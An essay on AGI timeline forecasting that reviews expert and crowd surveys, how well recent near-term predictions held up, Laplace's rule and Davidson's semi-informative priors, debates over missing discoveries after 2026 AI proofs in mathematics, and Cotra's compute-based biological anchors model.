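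Under the panel's unusually specific definition, AGI is a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it may cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. Panelists estimated the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and the year in which they expected that agreement if it happened.

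The median expert gave an 80 percent chance of agreement before 2100. Assuming it happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a median year of 2047.

"Experts expect AGI by 2050" leaves out the condition. If there is an 80 percent chance that the panel ever agrees this century, and half of that falls before 2050, the chance of agreement by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent. By the same sum it is 20 percent by 2039 and 60 percent by 2065. The even-odds year therefore lies in the late 2050s. (This is only approximate, since the median answers to two questions need not belong to the same person.)

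The definition also makes the date harder to compare with the AI Impacts result. LEAP leaves out physical work and allows a machine to cost more than a person, which should make AGI arrive earlier than HLMI, yet LEAP's date is later. Perhaps experts expect their colleagues to be slow to agree, or a panel that includes economists and policy researchers is more cautious than one made up of AI researchers.

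Letting the panel vote gives the forecast a definite outcome, whereas nobody had the authority to settle the argument when Brockman announced in September 2026 that AGI had arrived. But forecasts of a vote can be misread. In its first wave, LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would later pick each description. The institute then reported the average answer for rapid progress, 23 percent, as the probability that experts gave it. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a forum post, objected that a predicted share of the vote is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55 percent of the vote may be 90 percent sure that the candidate will win. The institute corrected its wording, and the AGI question in the eighth wave avoids the problem by asking directly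 for a probability.

The same post cites an extreme wording effect from an earlier survey by the institute on human extinction by 2100. Respondents who answered in percentages gave a median of 5 percent. When the question asked for odds of "1 in X" and listed examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. One of the LEAP report's authors replied that this has more to do with how people handle tiny probabilities than with phrasing in general. That is fair, and most respondents to these surveys don't consider AGI by 2050 a tiny probability, so the doubling from 17 to 34 years is a better guide to how much wording affects AGI forecasts.

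Crowd forecasts give earlier dates than either survey. On Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit and revise predictions, forecasts for both a weaker and a stronger version of AGI have shortened from 50 years to five, according to Sarma and colleagues. Counted from 2025, that means around 2030, even for a version that includes robotics. The Metaculus questions set their own thresholds for AGI and the forecasters are self-selected, so part of the gap between 2030 and 2050 comes from asking different people about different events.

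### Disagreement that better definitions would not remove

Sarma and colleagues conclude that forecasters would disagree even if AGI were carefully defined. They find that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive. This is a judgement from a review of the field, not an experimental result, but LEAP, whose panelists all read the same questions, provides some direct support for it. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the most optimistic quarter of panelists gave an 81 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem (a famous mathematical problem with a million-dollar prize) by 2040, while the least optimistic quarter gave 30 percent. For AI-discovered drugs' share of newly approved drug sales in 2040, the corresponding forecasts were 50 and 10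 percent.

Researchers also underestimate how much they disagree. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, only 10 percent thought their view of when HLMI would arrive differed "a lot" from the typical researcher's, and 44 percent said "not much". Respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else.

The way a survey recruits respondents can shift its result by more than that. AI Digest, which publishes explainers and forecasting surveys, recruited 421 forecasters for its 2025 survey, mostly through social media and its newsletter. The survey used the same definition of HLMI as AI Impacts, and half of the respondents expected HLMI by 2030. According to Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI and helped analyse the survey, the respondents were mostly people early in their careers who were worried about catastrophe.

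*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found an even wider gap between Anthropic's staff and the public. It reported that 91 percent of staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of US adults. Over half of the staff also expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then, compared with 5 percent of US workers. Staff can see models before release, which is a good reason to listen to them. But they also chose to work at a company built on the expectation of rapid progress, and their jobs are unusually suited to AI.

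### How the forecasts have turned out

No one can score a forecast of AGI in 2050 yet, but many of the people who make such forecasts have also made predictions about the next year or two. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared several groups' forecasts with what happened over 18 months. Epoch AI had earlier checked the AI Digest forecasts for 2025. The table shows their main results and one from LEAP.

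| What they forecast | Who made the forecast | Forecast | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research problems (human experts = 1), end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | 1.1 | 1.13 | Epoch AI |
| SWE-Bench Verified, real software bugs, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | 88% | 80.9% | Epoch AI |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | 62% | 82% | Epoch AI |
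| OSWorld, simple computer tasks, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | 60% | 72.6% | Epoch AI |
| FrontierMath, very hard maths problems, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | 40% | 40.7% | Epoch AI |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Epoch AI |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 | Todd |
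| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming, end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by end of 2025 | Todd |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | LEAP experts | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 | Todd |
| AI solves a famous open maths problem | AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 | Apparently September 2026 | Todd |

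Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. When they promised something in six months, a forecast of six to 18 months would have done well.

Todd is not a neutral judge, because he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. But the errors include his own forecast, made in August 2025, that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath at the end of 2026. It reached 40 percent a year early. He says that he didn't know whether a recent speed-up would last, so he often chose a forecast between the old trend and the new one. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

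The AI Digest group did better on benchmarks. Its median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, though the group overestimated performance on SWE-Bench Verified. It badly underestimated the companies' combined revenue, which grew nearly fivefold in a year when many respondents had assumed it would double or triple.

By spring 2026, the superforecasters were catching up with the experts. LEAP had asked its panel in 2025, and again nine months later, to rate AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-level scale. The superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 levels, about twice the experts' rise. They also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent success by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expected.

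The largest miss was in mathematics. Researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey expected AI to solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in 27 years, or about 2050. The median forecast in the December 2024 survey was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI's AI seems to have solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, although Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. If the Navier–Stokes solution holds, the December 2024 forecast was wrong by about 28 years, less than two years after it was made. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted such a result. Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy", and Todd had put the chance of a solution by December 2027 at 7 percent.

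The 2023 forecast already looked inconsistent. It placed HLMI, which covers every task, including proving theorems, in 2047, about three years before machines could solve a famous maths problem. Different respondents answered the two questions, and the formats differed, but the mismatch suggests that few respondents had worked out what would have to happen before HLMI.

### What near-term errors say about AGI dates

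Forecasters can revise a predicted date by comparing the actual pace of progress with the pace they predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) do this in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* for *AI 2027*, the April 2025 scenario they helped write, in which AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. They found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. At that pace, the 21 months between the scenario's publication and the start of 2027 become about 32, which moves the start of the period to late 2027. The same calculation moves the end to mid-2029. By July 2026, with more data, they put the pace at about 75 percent.

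The method is reasonable over a few years if AGI lies further along the same path as the milestones, but it fails over decades. In December 2024, researchers expected a famous maths problem to take about 30 years. It seems to have taken less than two, which would make AI roughly 17 times as fast as they had expected. If we shortened the 2023 forecast for HLMI by the same factor, HLMI would have arrived in early 2025, which it did not. Todd's rule for company leaders has a similar problem. Multiplying Hassabis's AGI forecast of two to three years by a factor of one to three gives a range of two to nine years, but Todd checked the rule on events only months away.

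In its review, Epoch AI compared respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The first group made bolder predictions about benchmarks, but the two groups scored about the same overall, and the second group's slight lead was not statistically significant. One year of results was therefore not enough to tell whose AGI date was better. However, all of these respondents were fairly bullish, and including people who expect HLMI in 2100 might have revealed a clearer difference.

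Two forecasters can agree about next year's benchmark results and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, whose median for AGI was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who expects it to take several decades. They disagree mainly about how well benchmark scores predict ability at real work. Benchmarks tend to use well-defined tasks with quick feedback, while real research involves long, open-ended projects where nobody knows the right answer in advance. If Erdil is right, fast progress on benchmarks is weak evidence that AI will soon be able to do the remaining jobs.

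The mathematics results weaken that position but don't refute it. Armstrong and colleagues had used a famous unsolved problem as their example of insight, a kind of progress nobody can schedule, and AI has now supplied that kind of insight. But other people or a computer can check whether a proof is correct, and most work can't be checked that way. AI may master everything that can be checked and still struggle to run a company or wire a house.

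Forecasters repeatedly underestimated what AI could do, which is a good reason to bring forward dates for AGI defined by cognitive ability. They did not underestimate its effect on GDP or employment, so the case for bringing forward dates that depend on machines replacing workers is much weaker. The HLMI date of 2047 and LEAP's date of 2050 don't take account of the largest surprise so far, the Navier–Stokes result. The first comes from October 2023, and the second comes from a survey wave that closed four months before the result. Forecasters who follow AI full-time have already reacted to other news. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved their forecast for an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to 2027, after an estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026).

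## Forecasts based on the number of missing discoveries

Surveys collect dates without the reasoning behind them. McCarthy did give his, and its two unknowns, the number of missing discoveries and the time each would take, are easy to turn into arithmetic. Suppose AGI needs n discoveries, made one after another, and each takes t years on average. The expected wait is n × t years. One discovery at 5 years gives McCarthy's lower figure, and twenty at 25 years each give his upper one. (These inputs are only an illustration, since McCarthy never put numbers on n or t.)

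Luck affects how long each discovery takes, which widens the range. Suppose n discoveries must be made one after another, and each takes t years on average. If each is equally likely to come at any moment, however long people have already waited for it, the standard deviation of the total wait is t × √n years.

| Discoveries needed (n) | Average years for each (t) | Expected wait | Standard deviation |
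|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 years | 5 years |
| 2 | 25 | 50 years | 35 years |
| 10 | 10 | 100 years | 32 years |
| 20 | 25 | 500 years | 112 years |

Luck can shorten an expected wait of 500 years to 400 or lengthen it to 600, but it is very unlikely to shorten it to 5. If a forecaster thinks the first and last rows are equally likely, only about 9 percent of the variance in the forecast (the square of its standard deviation) comes from luck. The other 91 percent comes from not knowing which row is right. Luck matters even less if progress consists of many small steps. For example, 2,000 minor advances, one every three months on average, would also take 500 years, give or take 11.

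### Laplace's rule

A forecaster with no idea of n or t still knows that researchers have been trying to build AGI since 1956 without success. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how to estimate a probability from a record like this. His example was the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far.

Treat each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, p, and start by regarding every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The chance of failing n years in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Averaged over all values of p, this is

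∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1)

In the same way, the chance of failing n + m years in a row is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second result by the first gives the chance that the next m years all fail, given that the first n did, which is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The chance of success within m more years is whatever remains:

m/(n + m + 1)

From 1956 to 2026, n is 70. The chance of AGI reaches 10 percent after about 8 years (roughly 2034), 50 percent after 71 years (roughly 2097) and 90 percent after about 640 years (roughly 2665).

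The range of 8 to 640 years is close to McCarthy's 5 to 500 partly by coincidence, since the same rule would have given 2 to 153 years in 1972, when n was 16. But the rule always puts the 90th percentile 81 times as far away as the 10th, and McCarthy's upper figure was 100 times his lower one. You get a range about that wide if you know almost nothing except that AGI hasn't happened yet.

Laplace's rule leaves out all evidence of progress. It would give the same dates if the best AI of 2026 could still barely play chess. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, shows how much this can matter. At the start of 2026, the rule gave about a 1 in 170 chance of a proof that year. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi, 2026)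 reports a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades about dangerous AI, that a week earlier forecasters had still expected a proof in 2035. The forecasters could see how quickly AI was improving at mathematics and did much better than the rule, but their date was still nine years too late.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, is the best-known attempt to improve on Laplace's rule. A prior is what a forecaster believes before looking at the detailed evidence. Davidson imagined someone who had been isolated since 1956 and received only yearly updates on the number of AI researchers, the compute they used and whether AGI existed. Davidson then asked what that person should have believed about AI timelines by 2021.

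Laplace's rule, applied at the end of 2020, gives a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson thought this was much too high because the rule's early forecasts are absurdly optimistic. In 1956, it would have given a 50 percent chance of AGI within a year and 91 percent within ten. The early figures also depend on the arbitrary choice of trial length. Counting each month as a trial, instead of each year, raises the ten-year chance from 91 to 99 percent.

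Davidson's remedy was to replace the initial 50 percent with a much lower chance, 1/N, that the first year of work succeeds. With his preferred setting for how quickly failures should reduce confidence, the chance of success within m more years becomes

m/(N + n + m − 1)

Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's rule again. This forecaster begins with even odds of success within the first N − 1 years.

To choose N, Davidson listed 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields had reached, in a median time of 75 years. Because successes are easier to remember than failures, he put the chance that such a field succeeds within a century at 25 percent, which makes N about 300. Technologies that transform work and society are rare enough to suggest that N should be above 130. Famous mathematical conjectures had about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled in any given year, though he thought they resembled AGI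 the least. He chose 300 as his central value and considered anything from 100 to 1,000 reasonable.

The formula gives these waits from the end of 2026:

| Chance of success in the first year | 10 percent chance within | 50 percent chance within | 90 percent chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 8 years | 71 years | 639 years |
| 1/100 | 19 years | 169 years | 1,521 years |
| 1/300 (Davidson's central value) | 41 years | 369 years | 3,321 years |
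| 1/1,000 | 119 years | 1,069 years | 9,621 years |

The choice of N therefore matters far more than 70 years of failure. Anyone who already expected AGI to take centuries should hardly be surprised that it didn't arrive in the first 70 years, so they shouldn't become much more pessimistic.

These figures treat each calendar year as one trial, so a year of work in 1960 counts as much as one in 2020. Davidson also tried defining trials by growth in total research and in the compute used for the largest systems. Both were growing fast, so more trials would fit into the years to 2036. His central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 rose from 4 percent with calendar years to 8 percent with research effort and 15 percent with compute. In the compute version, hardware affects even a forecast based on discoveries, because a bigger experiment counts as another chance to make one.

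Davidson combined the three versions, gave a 10 percent weight to AGI being impossible, and arrived at an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100. He acknowledged that he set the weights by intuition. Other inputs he found plausible gave chances from 1 to 18 percent by 2036.

McCarthy might have objected that AGI needs several discoveries in sequence, not a single breakthrough. Davidson also tested models that require several steps. They gave much lower chances of AGI in the early years, but after a few decades they agreed with the simpler model to within a factor of two, because by then only one step may remain, as far as the forecaster knows.

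The probability assigned to the "first trial" doesn't have to describe a real event in 1956. It can express how long a forecaster would have expected AGI to take, which people can debate sensibly. This answers a comment on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a visual guide to the model, in which a reader argues that the first trial isn't a clear-cut event, so its probability means nothing and the method is "useless".

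A more serious problem, which Davidson lists among the method's weaknesses, is that it leaves out evidence about how close current systems are to AGI. In 2021 he thought this made his near-term estimates too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. By late 2026 the same omission makes them too low. His comparison with mathematical conjectures is particularly outdated, because its yearly rate of 1 in 170 came from conjectures that only people were working on. De Toffoli and Duede recount in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that OpenAI released hundreds of solutions to long-standing mathematical questions in October 2026.

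### Asking how far each field has come

Robin Hanson, the economist who in 2017 expected AGI in one to four centuries, had tried to measure the progress that these rules ignore. In 2012 Hanson, who had worked in AI from 1985 to 1993, went back to a conference in his old specialty and asked a few people with twenty years' experience how much of the distance to human-level ability their area had covered in that time. He reports in *AI Progress Estimate* that they roughly agreed with his own guess of 5 to 10 percent and had not noticed any acceleration. At that rate, the remaining distance would take another 180 to 380 years. He concluded that there was probably "at least a century to go" and maybe a great many centuries.

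Hanson went on adding answers from other specialists until 2017. The last column below extends each one at a constant pace.

| Who and when | Field | Progress in 20 years | Years left at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | Reasoning by analogy | 5% | 380 |
| Murray Shanahan, 2012 | Representing knowledge | 10% | 180 |
| Claire Cardie, 2013 | Language | 20% | 80 |
| Boi Faltings, 2013 | Solving problems with many constraints | Already past human level | 0 |
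| Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Over 1,980 |
| Henry Kautz, 2016 | Language | 10% | 180 |
| Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | Explanations that people can understand | Under 0.5% | Over 3,980 |

The method has produced poor forecasts for language. Cardie's answer, the most optimistic for any unfinished field, implied human-level ability in about 2093, and Kautz's implied about 2196. Husfeldt's implied that machines would not explain themselves as well as people until around the year 6000. Language models now hold conversations, write code and explain it on request. Dollar's estimate for robotic hands has held up much better.

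The extrapolation fails when progress compounds. Money that doubles every year can take a long time to reach 1 percent of a target, then pass the target in only seven more years. Hanson asked the specialists about acceleration, and the later answers are a reason for caution. Three of the last four specialists, who replied between July 2015 and September 2017, had noticed a recent speed-up in their fields, compared with only one of the earlier ones.

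Progress in individual fields is also hard to convert into a date. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* assumes that human-level AI arrives when the median field reaches human level, but notes that a few fields might be enough, or that an essential one might not exist yet. In that last case, nobody can say what fraction of the field is complete, and the forecast again depends on McCarthy's unknown discoveries.

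Hanson doubts that such discoveries matter much. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he argues that AI progress is unlikely to be "lumpy", meaning it probably won't come in a few big jumps. His evidence is that no academic field looks lumpy when measured by citations per paper. This evidence is rather indirect, because citations measure how much attention a paper gets from researchers, and a paper with an unremarkable number of citations could still greatly improve what machines can do.

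### Is anything still missing?

When Brockman announced in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, he was in effect setting n to zero. Most researchers had recently put it higher. AAAI (2025), a report on the future of AI research from the field's main scientific society, included a survey of 475 people. Asked whether scaling up current approaches would produce AGI, 76 percent answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". About 67 percent of respondents were academics and 19 percent worked for companies, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, so the survey reflects opinion in universities more than in the laboratories building the largest systems.

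The question covered all current approaches, though people often cite the result as a verdict on language models, as The Decoder did in its headline *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. The panel of 24 experienced researchers behind the report also named what it thought was missing: long-term planning, continual learning, a structured memory of past events, causal reasoning and a grasp of the physical world. Some of this now looks dated, since models often complete day-long software tasks. The complaint about memory was more specific, and it matches GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory storage in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues.

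We can infer little about dates from the 76 percent, though. It means most respondents thought n was at least one, but a researcher who expects the missing idea next year and one who expects it in 2300 would both have answered "unlikely".

Yann LeCun is the most prominent researcher to argue that the main approach is wrong. He left Meta to found AMI Labs and considers language models a dead end (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026). He explained why in Seoul in October 2026, according to a Chinese news report (IT之家, *“AI教父”杨立昆*, 2026). A language model learns to predict the next word. LeCun thinks this works well for programming and mathematics, which consist of fairly predictable sequences, but most of what happens in the physical world is much harder to predict. A teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, but nobody has built a car that drives itself everywhere, or a robot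 that can do a job without being trained for it. He wants "world models" instead, which would learn physical laws and cause and effect to predict the results of their own actions.

The driving example shows that machines learn inefficiently. That is decisive if AGI means learning new skills as quickly as people do, as in Chollet's definition, but less so if it means doing the work people do. A company can train a system on millions of hours of driving and copy the result into every car, so it doesn't need a machine that learns in an afternoon. LeCun's company also exists to build the alternative he recommends.

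Hassabis shares some of LeCun's doubts but not his conclusion. In June 2026 he was sceptical that models trained only on text and code could lead to AGI, and said that intelligence has to understand the physical world, according to AI科技大本营's *“现代AI九成突破都来自我们！”面对核心团队被挖，谷歌DeepMind掌门人的回应挺硬* (2026). This is one reason DeepMind builds video models. At MIT on 3 December, just after moving from chief executive of DeepMind to chairman, he said that AGI might be only a few years away but that current systems still lacked consistency and originality, according to 虎嗅网's *诺奖得主哈萨比斯* (2026). They still make mistakes on basic questions, and they cannot come up with a hypothesis like Riemann's.

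LeCun and Hassabis agree that at least one discovery is still missing. They disagree about whether the missing pieces can be developed from companies' existing systems, and how long that will take. If each of Hassabis's two gaps needs one discovery, his October forecast of two to three years allows 12 to 18 months for each. McCarthy's upper figure allowed 25 years for each of twenty discoveries. In April, Hassabis had also called compute the biggest bottleneck, 澎湃新闻 reports.

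Yudkowsky makes the strongest recent case that existing methods will go much further. He wrote after the Riemann proof that the methods behind it should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". This includes AI research, because developers can measure whether a new training method works better than the old one. His argument can hold even if some discoveries are still missing. If AI can help find them, the time per discovery (t) falls, and a large number of missing discoveries (n) need not mean AGI is far away. Two discoveries would take 50 years at 25 years each, but only two years at one year each.

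### What the mathematics of 2026 shows

AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős in May 2026, and by the end of November it had solved two Millennium Prize problems. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a result on Navier–Stokes, stronger than OpenAI's, on the same day as the Riemann proof. The Riemann proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Independent mathematicians ran it through several checkers, and the next day the organisations behind Lean and its main mathematical library declared "full confidence" that it was correct.

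Armstrong and colleagues had used the same problem in 2014 as their example of an insight whose timing nobody could predict. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) explains why he doesn't think the proof brings AGI much closer. Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, guided the work for months, and Marcus argues that an AGI would not have needed him. The proof also relied on Lean and on a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that people had spent years writing. Medicine, business and robotics have nothing comparable. Marcus compares the proof to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory, an astonishing use of brute force that didn't generalise to much else.

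Marcus's point about checking is a good one. LeCun's theory also allows for success in mathematics, so the proof refutes neither theory. But neither predicted how far checkable methods would go. Marcus says he predicted in 2024 that these methods would help mathematics more than other fields, yet in 2025 he dismissed Schmidt's forecast of such results.

The guidance argument is weaker. It fits the Riemann proof, but OpenAI released its hundreds of solutions less than a month after Navier–Stokes, so it is hard to believe that an exceptional mathematician spent months steering each one. The Deep Blue comparison is weaker still, because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude was already leading about a quarter of Anthropic's model research and development by August.

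Marcus also complained about the proof's length, which he put at 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge later admitted this figure was a joke and that the true length was about 60,000 pages. Even at that length, no one can get much from reading it. De Toffoli and Duede go further and argue that a real proof has to give people understanding, which this one does not. They may be right about the purpose of mathematics, but that has little bearing on when AGI will arrive, because a machine could do most jobs well by methods that nobody can follow.

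Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, but this does not pass Hassabis's test of originality, because Riemann posed the hypothesis. Originality is also harder to train and measure, because people have had plenty of practice at recognising a correct proof, but it can take decades to find out whether a new conjecture was worth posing. Testing is slower outside mathematics too, since a new way of training AI needs a training run and a new drug needs a clinical trial. Hassabis therefore expects mathematics and other fields with easily checked results to advance before the physical sciences, where somebody still has to do experiments.

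## Forecasts based on computing power

If enough computation can produce general intelligence, as it produced strong chess play, a forecaster can estimate when AGI will arrive without knowing how many discoveries are missing. The date depends on how much compute AGI needs, how much the largest training runs already use, and how fast that amount is growing.

Because compute grows by multiplication, the calculation uses logarithms:

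years to AGI = log(compute needed / compute available) / log(compute growth × algorithmic growth)

Both growth figures are yearly multiples, so multiplying them gives the yearly growth in effective compute. If AGI needs a million times the effective compute of today's largest model, and effective compute grows tenfold a year, the wait is log 1,000,000 / log 10, or six years. If AGI needs ten times more, the wait is only one year longer. If the requirement stays at a million times but growth is fivefold a year, the wait is nearly nine years.

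Epoch AI traces the approach to I. J. Good in the 1960s and names Hans Moravec as a notable later user. In 1998 Moravec estimated that a computer would need about a billion instructions per second to detect edges and motion as well as the human retina does. He took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gave 100 trillion instructions per second for the whole brain. He could then extend the trend in computer prices to forecast a date, as he had done in 1988, when his forecast was 2010.

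Moravec's figure is the cost of running a mind. It leaves out the cost of producing one, which for a neural network means training.

### Cotra's six anchors

Ajeya Cotra's report, known as Biological Anchors, tries to estimate how much computing power it would take to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, shared it in September 2020 in a forum post, *Draft report on AI timelines*, where she warned that her numbers were "very much in flux". Scott Alexander's article *Biological Anchors* (2022), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, suggests that such an AI would probably have to be about as smart as people, which makes it close to AGI.

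Cotra asked how much compute it would take to train this AI with the methods of 2020. Nobody had built one, so she used the human brain as proof that some amount of compute is enough. There are several ways to count the compute that "trained" the brain. A visual guide by Epoch AI lists her six answers and the weight she gave each.

| Anchor | What it counts | Median compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
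| Lifetime | One human brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized neural network that learns from feedback within 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A network with the brain's processing power and one parameter per byte of the human genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | The brain-sized network, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | The brain-sized network, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
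| Evolution | Every nervous system since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | All six anchors are much too low | Higher | 10% |

The evolution anchor has attracted the most ridicule. *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (Sempere, 2022) quotes the calculation. Cotra assumed that our average ancestor was about as complex as a nematode, a tiny worm, and that about 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time, together performing about 10²⁵ FLOP every second. Over roughly a billion years, or about 10¹⁶ seconds, that comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP. Alexander later gave the figure as 10⁴⁵, which is ten thousand times too high.

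At the other end, the raw estimate based on a human lifetime was about 10²⁷ FLOP. Cotra raised this to 10²⁸ and gave it little weight, partly because human inventions are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. The raw estimate also implied that a system as large as AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, had a good chance of being transformative, which AlphaStar was not.

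The three horizon anchors carry most of the weight. They start, as Moravec did, with the brain's processing power, then multiply it by the amount of experience a network needs:

training compute = FLOP per subjective second × number of examples × horizon length in subjective seconds

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second, which for reading is three or four words. The number of examples comes from measurements of how much data existing networks need as they get bigger. The horizon length is how much data it takes to tell whether a change has made the network better or worse. It is very short for a network that predicts the next word, but could be years for one that learns to run a company. Nobody could measure the right horizon length for transformative AI, and Cotra called it the largest source of uncertainty in the report.

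The six anchors span 13 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), but averaging their exponents by weight, leaving out the final 10 percent, gives a fairly clear central estimate of about 10³⁵ FLOP. GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP, or about 12 orders of magnitude less.

### From compute to a date

The compute requirement was one of four inputs. Cotra also needed forecasts for algorithms, the price of compute and spending:

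- Better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years. She also capped the total gain, at a level that depended on the anchor.
- The price of compute would halve about every two and a half years, until it had fallen by a factor of a million.
- Spending on the largest training run would rise quickly until 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1 percent of the GDP of the richest country. She based this limit on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.

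Together, these rates multiply effective compute by about 2.5 each year from 2025. At that pace, growth of 12 orders of magnitude would take about 30 years, or until 2050 if counted from 2020. The full model, which used a probability distribution for the compute requirement, gave a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and 78 percent by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050. The simple calculation matches the full model closely partly by luck, because she expected faster growth before 2025 and slower growth once spending reached its limit.

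Cotra had reasons to treat compute as the main constraint, a view nearly opposite to McCarthy's. Researchers had proposed many successful methods decades before there was enough compute to make them competitive. Epoch AI's guide adds that compute had grown by a factor of 10 billion since 2010, while algorithmic efficiency had improved only 44-fold since 2012. That comparison overstates hardware's advantage because the 44-fold figure comes from a single task.

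She also didn't claim that companies would build AGI this way. Training one enormous model with 2020 methods is a brute-force approach, and somebody might find a cheaper one first, so the date when brute force becomes affordable is better read as a soft upper limit.

### Davidson's 2023 model

Tom Davidson, who had published the semi-informative priors in 2021, extended Cotra's model in 2023. His report for Open Philanthropy represents every improvement in algorithms as an increase in an efficiency multiplier. In the model, AGI comes only from improving and scaling up current methods, not from a new paradigm.

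Davidson's main addition was the assumption that AI systems start to help with research before they reach AGI. He guessed that AI able to do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, would take about 10,000 times less effective compute to train than AGI. In his forecast, these earlier systems speed up work on both chips and algorithms. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* (2023) reports that he expected about three years between AI that could do 20 percent of jobs and AI that could do all of them.

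This feedback moved the median date from 2053 to 2043, according to Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026). By then even 2043 seemed late to him, and he put current opinion at the late 2020s to the 2040s. AI had barely begun to speed up its own research, so this speedup could not explain why forecasts had moved so far, and he looked for the mistake in the other inputs.

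### How the inputs turned out

In 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's inputs with newer data from Epoch AI, and Alexander applied the results to Cotra as well. Both forecasters had estimated spending and the price of compute well, so they had more or less foreseen the boom in data centres. They had left out the trend towards longer training runs. Their largest error was in algorithmic progress, which they had put at about 30 percent a year when it was actually about 200 percent.

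Growth of 30 percent multiplies efficiency by 1.3 each year, and growth of 200 percent multiplies it by 3. Algorithms were therefore improving as much in one year as Cotra and Davidson had expected them to in about four.

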